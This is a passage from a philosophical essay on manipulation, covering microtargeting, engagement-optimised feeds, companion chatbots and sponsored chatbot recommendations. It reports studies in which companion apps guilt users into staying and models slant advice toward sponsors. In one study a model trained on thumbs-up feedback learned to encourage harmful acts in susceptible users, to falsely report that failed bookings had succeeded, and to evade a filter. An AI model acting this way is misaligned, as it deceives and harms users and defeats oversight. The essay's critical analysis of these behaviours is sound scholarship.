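| (b) Not listening to her | It studies how she writes and takes no interest in her opinions. |
| (c) Keeping her in the dark | It doesn't tell her why she sees this version. |
| (d) Not checking that she understands | It doesn't check. At most she once clicked "accept" on terms she hadn't read. |
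| (e) Not asking permission | It asks for her vote, but not for the use of her posts. |
| (f) Making it harder to protest | This depends on whether she can easily find a setting that turns targeting off. |
| (g) Pressuring her | Not obviously, since she can vote for someone else, but frightening her is a mild kind of pressure. |
| (h) Forcing her to consent | No. |
| (i) Silencing her or discrediting her protest | No, unless she complains and the party brushes her off. |
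| (j) Tricking her into consenting | Yes, if her vote counts as her consent and the advert misleads her. |
| (k) Tricking her into being used | Yes, if the advert misleads her. |

The party does badly on the first four items, but so does a party that puts the same leaflet through every door. Jongepier and Wieland don't want to condemn leaflets. They say the requirements don't apply when the person would be sufficiently likely to agree, as with the lost hikers who follow a stranger down the mountain. Most people presumably accept leaflets as part of an election. A party can't assume the same about personality profiles. Carrella and colleagues note that surveys show people disapprove of microtargeting, especially in politics.

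So the party probably wrongs Sanne by not telling her what it is doing, but that alone isn't manipulation. Another party might secretly work out from her posts that she has small children and send her an accurate summary of its childcare policy. That party would be hiding just as much from her, and she might be annoyed to find out, but the summary would only help her decide.

Jongepier and Wieland put most weight on (k). The country can't be both safer than ever and in danger, so the party must be giving either Sanne or Daan a false belief. They think a party can also trick people without saying anything false, and borrow an example from Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues. A politician has data suggesting that Alice dislikes immigrants, and so promises in an advert shown to her to curtail immigration. Bob seems more progressive, so in his advert the politician promises to fight discrimination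 against immigrants looking for work. The politician could keep both promises. But Alice and Bob each get a misleading idea of what the politician cares about most, and neither sees the other's advert, which would correct it.

A trick is harder to find in the first Dutch experiment. If the green party makes the same promises to everyone and only phrases them more forcefully for extraverts, the adverts don't have to give anyone a false belief about the party. The forceful wording may still affect people's judgement without giving them a reason, as Dr Rasmussin's choice of statistics affected Ms Jackson's. Anyone who counts that as a trick would have to say what a good response to the advert would be and how the wording prevents it.

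### Tricking and the circle

Jongepier and Wieland see that they face a circular problem much like the one "genuine" consent created for the combined definition. They say that manipulating Sanne is wrong because she hasn't genuinely consented, but to explain why her consent isn't genuine, they may have to say that the party manipulated her.

They try to avoid the circularity by relying on the failure to care instead of on manipulation, and the list is supposed to describe that failure independently. This works for most of the items, since we can tell whether a party asked Sanne's permission, or told her about her profile, without knowing whether it manipulated her. But the party with the childcare policy also fails on these items.

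This way of avoiding circularity works for the advert only if "tricking" isn't just another word for manipulating. Jongepier and Wieland say that tricking someone generally involves misleading them. We can describe misleading without mentioning consent or manipulation, by saying that the party gets Sanne to believe something false or gives her a lopsided picture of its priorities. On this reading, the explanation is not circular. It is that the party misleads Sanne, that people who mislead voters don't really care whether those voters agree, and that this is why the party wrongs her.

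That is a reasonable explanation of a wrong, but it applies to the advert because of what the advert does, or is meant to do, to Sanne's reasoning. A supporter of the rational-agency account could accept the whole explanation and say that the party manipulates her because it misleads her. The lack of care would then explain why misleading her is so objectionable, much as Renzo's Kantian claims explain why it is wrong to turn people's agency against itself.

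Jongepier and Wieland also consider the objection that missing consent doesn't explain what is wrong here. Even asking for consent can be wrong, as when someone asks the first woman who walks into a meeting whether she would mind making the coffee. It remains wrong if the person asks politely and cares about her answer. Likewise, playing on Sanne's fears to win votes may simply be wrong, and her lack of consent may be irrelevant to why. They reply that anyone who says this must explain why it is wrong without ultimately relying on what people would or wouldn't agree to. They admit that they don't fully agree with each other about how to answer the objection.

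### Caring about what people really want

In *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, from the same collection, Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen (2022) criticise a different kind of indifference, that of shops and platforms. They ask whether companies care about their customers' autonomy, which they understand as acting on desires that one doesn't regard as alien. A gambling site undermines autonomy by tempting people who wish they could stop. A shop that knows a customer loves running, and shows her its own shoes when she needs a pair, leaves her autonomy intact. A fitness app may promote autonomy by getting people to take the run they had been putting off. Nys and Engelen think something is wrong in all three cases, because the companies care about what people really want only as far as it is profitable.

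Someone can show one of these kinds of care without the other. A bookmaker might ask a compulsive gambler plainly whether he wants to bet, and be ready to accept a no. He would come close to meeting Jongepier and Wieland's demands, but Nys and Engelen would object if he didn't care that the gambler will hate himself for saying yes. A political party might read Sanne's private messages without permission because it sincerely wants to learn what she hopes for from a government, and then write its programme to match. Nys and Engelen would object to this much less than Jongepier and Wieland would.

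Neither kind of indifference is enough for manipulation. Nys and Engelen quote Adam Smith's remark that we don't owe our dinner to the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer or the baker. A baker who doesn't care whether his customers have resolved to give up cake doesn't manipulate them by selling it. Nys and Engelen can agree, because they also expect manipulation to involve sneaky, non-rational means. But they reject definitions that mention only the means, and require an intention to steer people towards the manipulator's ends. Yawning is contagious and bypasses people's reason, but someone who yawns without meaning to spread it hasn't manipulated anyone.

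Jongepier and Wieland don't claim to define manipulation. They contrast their project with Klenk's, which defines manipulation as a kind of carelessness. Jongepier and Wieland's account would make a poor definition because, like Kleingeld's, it covers forced medical trials as well as manipulation. It may also leave out some cases of manipulation, such as when Irving frightened Tonya at her own request.

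Jongepier and Wieland's account also has no against-interests condition. They imagine someone who gets money out of a friend by a false promise, invests it, and gives everything to a charity the friend wants to support. They think he still uses his friend merely as a means. They take the same view of microtargeting that benefits the voter, and say that many, if not all, of their requirements apply to it. So on their account, if the party wins, governs well and leaves Sanne better off than its rivals would have, it has still wronged her. On a welfare reading, the combined definition implies that the party didn't even manipulate her if it could expect this result.

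## A feed optimised for engagement: manipulation without a manipulator's intention

Someone who writes a frightening advert aimed at introverts means to frighten them. A recommender system can come to use a similar tactic without anyone having thought of it. These systems select which posts, videos and alerts each user sees, and providers often set them to maximise engagement, which includes clicks, replies and time spent.

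A system that optimises a feed for engagement starts with records of what people saw and what they did next. It learns from these to predict what a particular user will do with each item it could show her. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. The system uses these predictions to score each item, shows the user the items with the highest scores, and adds her response to the records.

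Alerts can work in the same way. Suppose an engineer writes a dozen phrasings for telling people about activity on their posts, including "People are reacting to your post", with nothing special in mind. After a few million alerts, the system has learned that this phrasing is unusually good at bringing back people who have posted something personal and checked the app several times since, especially around bedtime. A person who chose the phrasing and timing for that reason would be playing on those users' insecurity. The system has only correlations between phrasing, time of day, past behaviour and minutes spent in the app, and the engineers may never look at them.

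*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes other tactics that a system could learn without its designers intending it. It might steer people into a long video series that they keep watching only because they have already spent so much time on it. A system that optimises for engagement over months has more opportunity to do this than one that optimises for the next click, since no single recommendation can make anyone addicted. But engineers may push even a system with short-term targets towards such tactics if they keep retraining it and adjusting it in whatever way earns the most.

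### Minutes and welfare

Priya posted a photo of herself this evening and is nervous about it. The system can send her one of two alerts. Alert A says that a friend has posted pictures of a walk they took together. It would keep her on the app for 10 minutes and add 5 to her welfare on a hypothetical scale. Alert B says "People are reacting to your post", although only two people have liked it. She would spend 14 minutes looking for reactions that aren't there and go to bed uneasy, which would lower her welfare by 3. A system that maximises time on the app would send B because it keeps her there longer.

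Now the provider adds Priya's welfare to the score, with a weight λ:

score = minutes + λ × value to the user

A scores 10 + 5λ and B scores 14 − 3λ, so B wins only if λ is below 0.5.

Then a third alert becomes available. Alert C tells Priya that her sister has posted the first pictures of her new baby. It would keep her for 16 minutes and is worth +6.

| Alert | Minutes | Value to Priya | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 1 |
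|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: friend's pictures | 10 | +5 | 10 | 12.5 | 15 |
| B: "People are reacting" | 14 | −3 | 14 | 12.5 | 11 |
| C: sister's baby | 16 | +6 | 16 | 19 | 22 |

The system now sends C even if λ is zero, so Priya gets the alert that is best for her although the system gives no weight to her good.

A system built to harm Priya would have a negative λ. If λ were below −2/9, it would send B even with C available, losing two minutes of her attention to make her worse off. That is closer to Iago's attitude. Giving a person's interests no weight is therefore different from acting against them, and the combined definition requires the influence to go against them. Whether indifference leads to harm depends on how often what holds people's attention is also good for them.

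### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues studied a version of that question in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order, and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

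Twitter had found in its own tests that people spend more time on the service with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. But the participants liked the tweets the algorithm selected only slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.2 is commonly considered a small effect). They liked the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. These political tweets also expressed much more anger (a difference of 0.75) and left people feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17).

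The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study covers a single point in time. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram which found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. So the results are better evidence of what people want to see than of how a feed affects them.

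These results still make the against-interests condition awkward to apply. If "interests" means what people want on reflection, and their survey answers are a fair sign of that, the condition fits Twitter's selection of political tweets but not its selection of tweets as a whole, even though the same algorithm made both selections in the same way.

The researchers also re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's survey answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had few tweets to choose from, so a real service might do better. But the result suggests a feed could give people what they say they want without helping them judge politics more fairly.

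### Engagement in court

In August 2026, a judge in Santa Fe ruled that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had created a public nuisance. In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that Meta built features to optimise engagement and that these features harmed teenagers. An internal presentation from 2020 showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions leading to less time spent. Another, from 2022, reported that 18.3 per cent of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on algorithms, testified that Meta could choose other targets, for instance by asking users more often what they truly value. In the formula, this would mean raising λ.

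The judge also found that many people get real value from Meta's services. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico for teen mental health fund* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that he ordered restrictions on notifications and monthly limits on teenagers' use. But he did not order changes to the algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he cited free speech and the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Meta said it would appeal.

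In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman known as K.G.M. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds and autoplay, and jurors had to disregard the content she saw, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. The jury could find negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, without deciding that anyone wanted to hurt her. However, half the award was punitive, because the jurors also found malice, oppression or fraud (The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*, 2026). In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people (The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen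 in social media depression trial*, 2026).

Neither court had to decide whether anyone manipulated anyone, and neither case is a pure example of influence without intention, because people chose to build autoplay and endless scrolling. But the feed could keep a particular teenager awake without anyone having chosen which item to show them or at what time of night.

Autoplay also comes closer to fitting the strict bypassing account than most real influences do. Alert B gives Priya something to think about, but when the next video starts automatically, she may keep watching without asking herself whether to go on. But a radio station also plays one song after another, and few people would call that manipulation.

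### Recklessness and unconscious motives

Noggle, Renzo, and Susser and colleagues all require manipulators to have an intention, but nobody at the provider was trying to make Priya think her photo had attracted a lot of attention.

The philosopher Marcia Baron has a less demanding account of manipulation. She holds that it has a *mens rea* (in law, the mental element of a crime). Manipulators must intend to get someone to do something, and must have too little concern for that person as an agent in how they go about it. They needn't think of this as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe the second condition as recklessness about how one achieves one's aim. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson discuss Baron's view in "Manipulative machines", a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*.

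This fits the provider fairly well. It intends Priya, like everyone else, to open the app and stay, and it lets the system use whatever works. Its staff are reckless if they know that this includes playing on people's insecurities and do nothing, but they may only be negligent if they have never checked. The New Mexico court cites testimony that an internal report described autoplay, endless scrolling and trivial notifications as "addictive-like" as early as 2018, which points to recklessness in Meta's case.

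But the provider has the same attitude on evenings when the system sends alert C, so Baron's condition can't distinguish B from C, though it helps us decide who is to blame for B.

Kate Manne argues that the intention to manipulate can be unconscious. In her example, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. She has no conscious wish to make them feel guilty, yet Manne judges that she manipulates them. This seems right about Joan, who has a mind that could hold such a wish unconsciously. It is much less clear what it would mean for a program that ranks alerts by predicted minutes of use to have an unconscious wish.

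Pepp and colleagues keep Manne's verdict but drop the wish. They propose instead that an influence is manipulation only if the behaviour that produces it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence. Joan gives such gifts partly because they tend to make neglectful relatives feel guilty, whether or not she realises it. The condition excludes accidents. In one of their examples, a superstitious woman mistakes a streak of mud for a crack in the pavement and steps around it in fear. The mud gives her a false belief and a pointless fear, but it isn't there because it tends to frighten people.

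Alert B meets the condition. The system sent it because alerts like it bring back people like Priya, and they do so by making people think something is happening. If one of the two likes came from a former boyfriend and upset her, her distress would be more like the mud, because it played no part in why the system chose the alert.

Alert C also meets the condition, since the system sent it because news like this brings people back. But the condition is only a necessary one, and Pepp and colleagues mean it to be combined with an account of which influences are manipulative, such as Barnhill's or Wood's. C tells Priya about something she has good reason to want to see, whereas B misleads her. A rational-agency account supplies that distinction, and together with the condition it separates B from both C and the mud without attributing a mind to the system.

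Some people will still think that only a being with intentions can manipulate. Pepp and colleagues offer them two alternatives. One is to treat "the algorithm manipulates her" as useful loose talk, like saying that a crime scene suggests a burglary. The other is to ask which concept of manipulation would serve us best. A concept that doesn't require intentions is more useful for identifying and blocking sources of repeated bad influence, because regulators can't easily judge what people had in mind. This is a good argument for regulators, but it is less convincing in private life, where someone who learns that a friend manipulated her usually wants to know what the friend was thinking.

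### Klenk on carelessness

Klenk's own definition also doesn't require an intention to mislead. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he argues that manipulation is negligent influence, in which manipulators choose their method because it works, not because it reveals reasons to the target. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* compares this with Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. Liars want people to believe something false, while bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. Klenk's manipulators similarly don't care whether they help people see their reasons.

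Klenk reaches this view partly by considering a cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food first. The manager doesn't want students to choose it for bad reasons, although he accepts that they may. Klenk thinks the manager would seem no more manipulative if he did want that. So manipulation should be explained by what manipulators fail to aim at. Gorin's later view is similar, except that his manipulators deliberately fail to track reasons.

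Without the word "deliberately", the definition fits engagement optimisation very well. If λ is zero, the score does not depend on whether an alert gives Priya a reason to open the app, and the provider who chose that score was careless about her reasons in Klenk's sense.

But this also applies to alert C, because the system chose the news about the baby for the 16 minutes it was worth. Klenk would probably accept that this is manipulation, since he calls a politician manipulative if she wins votes with good arguments about the environment but does not care about it at all. But voters have a reason to mind what a politician cares about, because it affects what she will do in office. Priya, looking at pictures of her niece, has no such reason to mind why the system told her about them. Klenk's definition is better as a description of what is wrong with the provider's policy than as a test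 of each alert.

Klenk also separates manipulative behaviour from *manipulated* behaviour. He imagines that Iago turns out to be a cyborg, and observes that Othello's beliefs would be just as flawed. People can therefore ask whether technology manipulated them without first deciding whether it has intentions. He proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. The definition depends heavily on what that sense is, since a mugging is also an injustice that explains why the victim hands over her purse. It seems natural to exclude the mugging by requiring that the injustice work by distorting the person's view of her reasons.

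### Four ways to measure it

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation by AI might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on a definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can check for one by drawing a causal diagram and looking for a path from the system's actions, through people's behaviour, to its reward. Here the reward is the minutes Priya spends on the feed, so the path is short. But a system may not learn to do what it has an incentive to do, and an untrained system could send something manipulative by chance.

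*Intent* is meant to separate such accidents from systematic behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective, but they don't claim that it has a mind. One possible sign of intent is that the system adapts. If Priya stopped responding to B and the system switched to another phrasing that worked on the same insecurity, the pattern would be hard to explain as chance. By contrast, the maid who accidentally leaves Othello's handkerchief in Cassio's room would not leave another one if the first went unnoticed.

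*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Priya sees the alert, but doesn't know why it comes at bedtime. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because people who are aware of an influence are persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. That leaves out Zaire, who saw through the baby adverts and didn't agree to their influence, but wasn't coerced.

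*Harm* requires a comparison. Alert B leaves Priya 3 points worse off than no alert, but 8 points worse off than alert A, and even A leaves her a point worse off than C. Her whole feed could be compared with a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's or none at all, and Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing between these involves value judgements. The combined definition has the same problem whenever "interests" means welfare. When Margaret kept ringing Owen, the natural comparison was with her accepting his first answer, but a feed always has to put something at the top, so it has no equally obvious comparison.

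### Who uses Priya

On the Kantian definition, Priya is manipulated only if someone uses her merely as a means. The ranking system doesn't seem to qualify as that someone, because it has a target that engineers gave it but no ends of its own in Kant's sense, and it can't give or withhold the respect owed to a person.

The provider does have ends, and it uses Priya's time and attention to make money. If it would do this whether or not she agreed to the methods, it uses her merely as a means on Kleingeld's reading, even if nobody there has heard of her or of alert B. So a Kantian can say that the provider manipulates her through the system. In another chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation of this kind is an emergent phenomenon, more like collective action, that one can't trace to any individual's intentions.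 But they also warn against making the technology a scapegoat, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems.

The provider's lack of regard is the same for all three alerts, so the combined definition can separate them only by the against-interests condition. This works with the original numbers, because B is bad for Priya while A and C are good for her. But suppose that while looking for reactions she finds an old friend's message and goes to bed happy, as people in her position usually do, so that B is worth +3. The combined definition would then not count B as manipulation, although the alert still misleads her in the same way and the system still chose it because it does. Or suppose that C makes her lose sleep before an exam and is worth −4. The combined definition would then count C as manipulation, although it only gave her accurate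 news that she wanted. Under the rational-agency account, with Pepp and colleagues' condition added, the verdicts are the same whichever numbers we use.

It can also be applied if the provider disappears. Suppose the company goes bankrupt, the staff leave, and the servers run unattended for another week. On the third evening, Priya gets alert B. Nobody is using her attention now, because nobody will earn anything from her 14 minutes. A Kantian could reply that the former staff are still to blame, like someone who sets a trap and dies before it closes. That may well be right, but whether the alert manipulates Priya hardly seems to depend on whether the company is still in business.

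## Chatbots that serve their provider: the delayed goodbye and the paid recommendation

A chatbot writes its own messages and can tailor them to what a person has just typed, such as a goodbye, whereas a feed can only rank what other people have written.

Suppose Nora talks most evenings to a companion app, a chatbot marketed as a friend or partner. At eleven she types that she is going to bed. The app could wish her good night. It could also reply that it exists only for her and needs her to stay, or that it wants to tell her one more thing before she goes.

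### How companion apps answer a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps and found that such replies are common. OpenAI's model GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers judged the replies. They found manipulation in 59 per cent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57 per cent from Talkie, 31 per cent from Replika, 26.5 per cent from Character.ai and 13.5 per cent from Chai. They found none from Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation. Their average of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish; with it included, the average is about 31 per cent.

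The most frequent tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot or described it grabbing the user's arm. The audit doesn't show where these replies came from. Designers may have asked for them, the model may have learned them, or, on an app like Character.ai, the user who created the character may have made it clingy.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie's reply was either neutral or used one of five tactics from the audit. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people only read a short exchange with one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

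| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| The user hasn't answered a question | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| The chatbot needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

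All five tactics kept people longer, but even the most effective kept them for little more than a minute and a half. The researchers' main claim is that engagement rose by up to 14 times, which fits the number of messages better than the time people stayed, which rose about sixfold.

Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear the one more thing, and anger helped explain the extra messages under every tactic. Enjoyment and guilt didn't explain why people stayed, though guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for months. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people wrote at least once more after a manipulative reply. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent were polite about it. One told Jessie, "you're going to stop existing lol", and another offered to come back after eight.

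### What Nora loses

On Kleingeld's reading, Nora's case easily meets the part of the combined definition about using someone merely as a means. The provider makes money from her time, as Priya's does. When Nora says she wants to stop, the app increases its efforts to keep her there, which treats her refusal as an obstacle.

The against-interests condition is harder to apply. If "interests" means welfare, Nora probably loses a minute of sleep, but she may gain if she is lonely and the extra chat cheers her up. De Freitas's earlier research suggests that AI companions can relieve loneliness. The verdict would then vary from night to night, as it did for Priya's alerts when the numbers changed. What she wants on reflection is a better guide to her interests, since most people in the experiment repeated that they wanted to go, though some may have been glad they stayed.

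The people who only read an exchange lost no time, but they still rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply. One of these tactics, the promise of one more thing to say, made them no more likely to quit the app or criticise it publicly. They seem to have recognised it as manipulation without thinking that it did much damage. The ratings can't settle a definition, and some of these people may have assumed that the tactic usually harms its targets. But the ratings suggest that whether people call something manipulative doesn't depend on how much the target loses.

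A rational-agency account has to explain what goes wrong in Nora's thinking. Margaret truthfully told Owen that she would be alone at Christmas, which gave him a reason to visit. Nothing suggests that the app will miss Nora, so its plea gives her only an apparent reason to stay. Its promise of one more thing to say gives her a real reason if it has something to tell her, just as a friend's real news would. If the app makes something up once she asks, it has misled her.

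The people who answered politely are a less obvious case, because they knew what they wanted and said so. But someone who spends forty seconds reassuring a program is following a habit that makes sense with people, who have feelings to hurt. The chatbot's reply exploits that habit where the usual reason for it is missing. Someone who stays just long enough to call Jessie a weirdo, by contrast, has seen what the message is for. The attempt to manipulate her has largely failed, although the provider still gets its extra messages.

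### Training on a thumbs-up

A provider could end up with such replies just by training a model on what users like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Simulated users talked to the model and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it to produce more replies like the popular ones and fewer like the unpopular ones, and repeated the cycle.

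Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted encouragement. In another setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible, while the others rewarded good advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2 per cent and behave properly with everyone else. It identified the susceptible users from background details, which in the main version hinted that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The result held in a version without that hint.

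The remedies they tried worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change in the harmful models.

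The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce but is little evidence of how often commercial chatbots behave this way. They found the same pattern in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study of real people that Wen and colleagues did at about the same time, in which models trained on human ratings learned to convince the raters that wrong answers were right.

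Both definitions count the encouragement to take drugs as manipulation, since it harms the user and corrupts his judgement. They can disagree about whether the remark about the weather is manipulation. The remark may be true, and a traveller who stays at home may be spared a miserable weekend, in which case he is no worse off. But the model learned to mention the weather because it distracts from a failed booking. The traveller thinks he is getting advice about his trip and never learns that he has no ticket, which matters most. A paid recommendation can work the same way, by giving someone a true reason that serves somebody else's purpose.

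### Advertising in chatbots

By late 2026, advertising was an ordinary part of the largest chatbots. OpenAI began showing ads in February to adults in the United States on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, reports that the ads reach 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers have used them so far.

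OpenAI says that it labels the ads, keeps them visually separate from the answers, and doesn't let them influence what ChatGPT tells people. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. It keeps them away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*, he later came to accept some advertising but said that letting companies pay for a higher rank would be "catastrophic".

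Google shows ads in AI Mode, its conversational search. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* that the company extended them in October to about ten more countries, including India, Nigeria and Australia. Google previously showed no ads to people who connected apps such as Gmail to AI Mode, but it has started testing them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence* quotes Google's help page, which says that ads will not be "based directly" on anyone's inbox. But Google may also choose ads using the summaries and inferences it draws from connected apps to personalise answers.

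If OpenAI keeps to its rules, it sells ad space next to the answer. A labelled ad beside an honest answer needn't be manipulation on either definition, although people may reasonably object to the use of their past chats. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, questions whether users could trust the answer itself if a company trained the model to earn advertising revenue.

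### When the sponsor gets into the answer

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well chatbots can sell products. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, which the readers expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Depending on the group, the model described all the books neutrally, tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored one, did so with "Sponsored" labels and a warning, or did so while hiding its purpose.

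Afterwards, people could keep their book or take a dollar. They then learned which books were sponsored and could choose again.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book, once told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
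| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasion with the purpose hidden | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

(The detection score is the share of the books people named as promoted that really were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.)

People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time, so moving from a search page to a chat made little difference until the model tried to persuade them. The labels and warning helped people identify the sponsored books, but the fall in sales from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent was not statistically significant. When the model hid its purpose, it was less persuasive, but people found its promotion much harder to detect.

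The models rarely made outright false claims. They praised the sponsored books but described the others flatly and with warnings. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had added more caveats about its rivals. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so they can't be sure that the caveats caused the choices. But the pattern suggests that the models got people to choose the sponsored books largely by understating the merits of the others.

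In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested models' recommendations without any shoppers. They repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most leading models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as an unsponsored one when their instructions hinted at sponsorship. In the repeat, ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average, and two older OpenAI models did so 53 per cent of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1 per cent and zero respectively.

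The two experiments measure different things, so they can't show that a table protects shoppers better than a label does. A table might plausibly do so, because it lets shoppers see what the recommendation left out, while a label only identifies who paid. The table would help less if the provider told the model to slant it too.

### Leo's washing machine

Suppose Leo asks an assistant which washing machine to buy, and the maker of machine A is paying the assistant's provider. The assistant tells him that A is quiet and reliable, and that some owners of machine B find the door stiff. All of this is true, but the assistant doesn't mention that B is just as quiet, costs less and has a longer guarantee. Leo thinks it over and buys A.

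The combined definition is easy to apply if Leo pays more for a worse machine. But suppose A suits him better, because it fits under his counter and B doesn't, and the provider could have expected this from what he had told the assistant. On a welfare reading, he has lost nothing and the assistant hasn't manipulated him. The two experiments raise the same problem. A traveller who pays double for a similar flight plainly loses, but the readers kept their books at about the same rate in every group, so any loss was too small for the experiment to detect. Yet the assistant could be using the same technique in both cases, pushing one option because somebody paid for it.

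On the strict bypassing account, Leo isn't manipulated in either version, because he reasons about everything he hears. He may even reason well, since someone who asks for a comparison and hears one drawback of B can sensibly infer that the adviser looked for drawbacks in A too. The inference fails because the assistant chose what to mention for the sponsor's benefit. On a rational-agency account, the assistant should therefore count as misleading Leo about how much weight its reasons deserve, much as Jones misled his voters about what his Bible quotations meant.

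The cases of Nora and Leo also show why the choice of definition matters in practice. Klenk compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, since designers will look for what their definition picks out. A company that checks only for hidden influence could easily miss the open plea to Nora, and one that checks only for pressure will find nothing wrong with Leo's friendly and informative chat.

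### A salesperson and an adviser

Suppose Leo goes to a shop run by the maker of A, where Ines, who wears the company's badge, tells him exactly what the assistant told him. She seems to be doing an ordinary job. It would be odd if the same true sentences were manipulation from one speaker but not the other, unless the two cases differed in some other way.

The political theorists Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea propose that an influence is free of manipulation if and only if it meets two conditions. The first, suitable reasons, requires influencers to offer only reasons that they themselves think support the claim or choice. They needn't find the reasons decisive, so someone who never drinks can still recommend a local beer. The second, testimonial honesty, requires them to intend to give true and relevant information and not to hide anything that bears on their own intentions.

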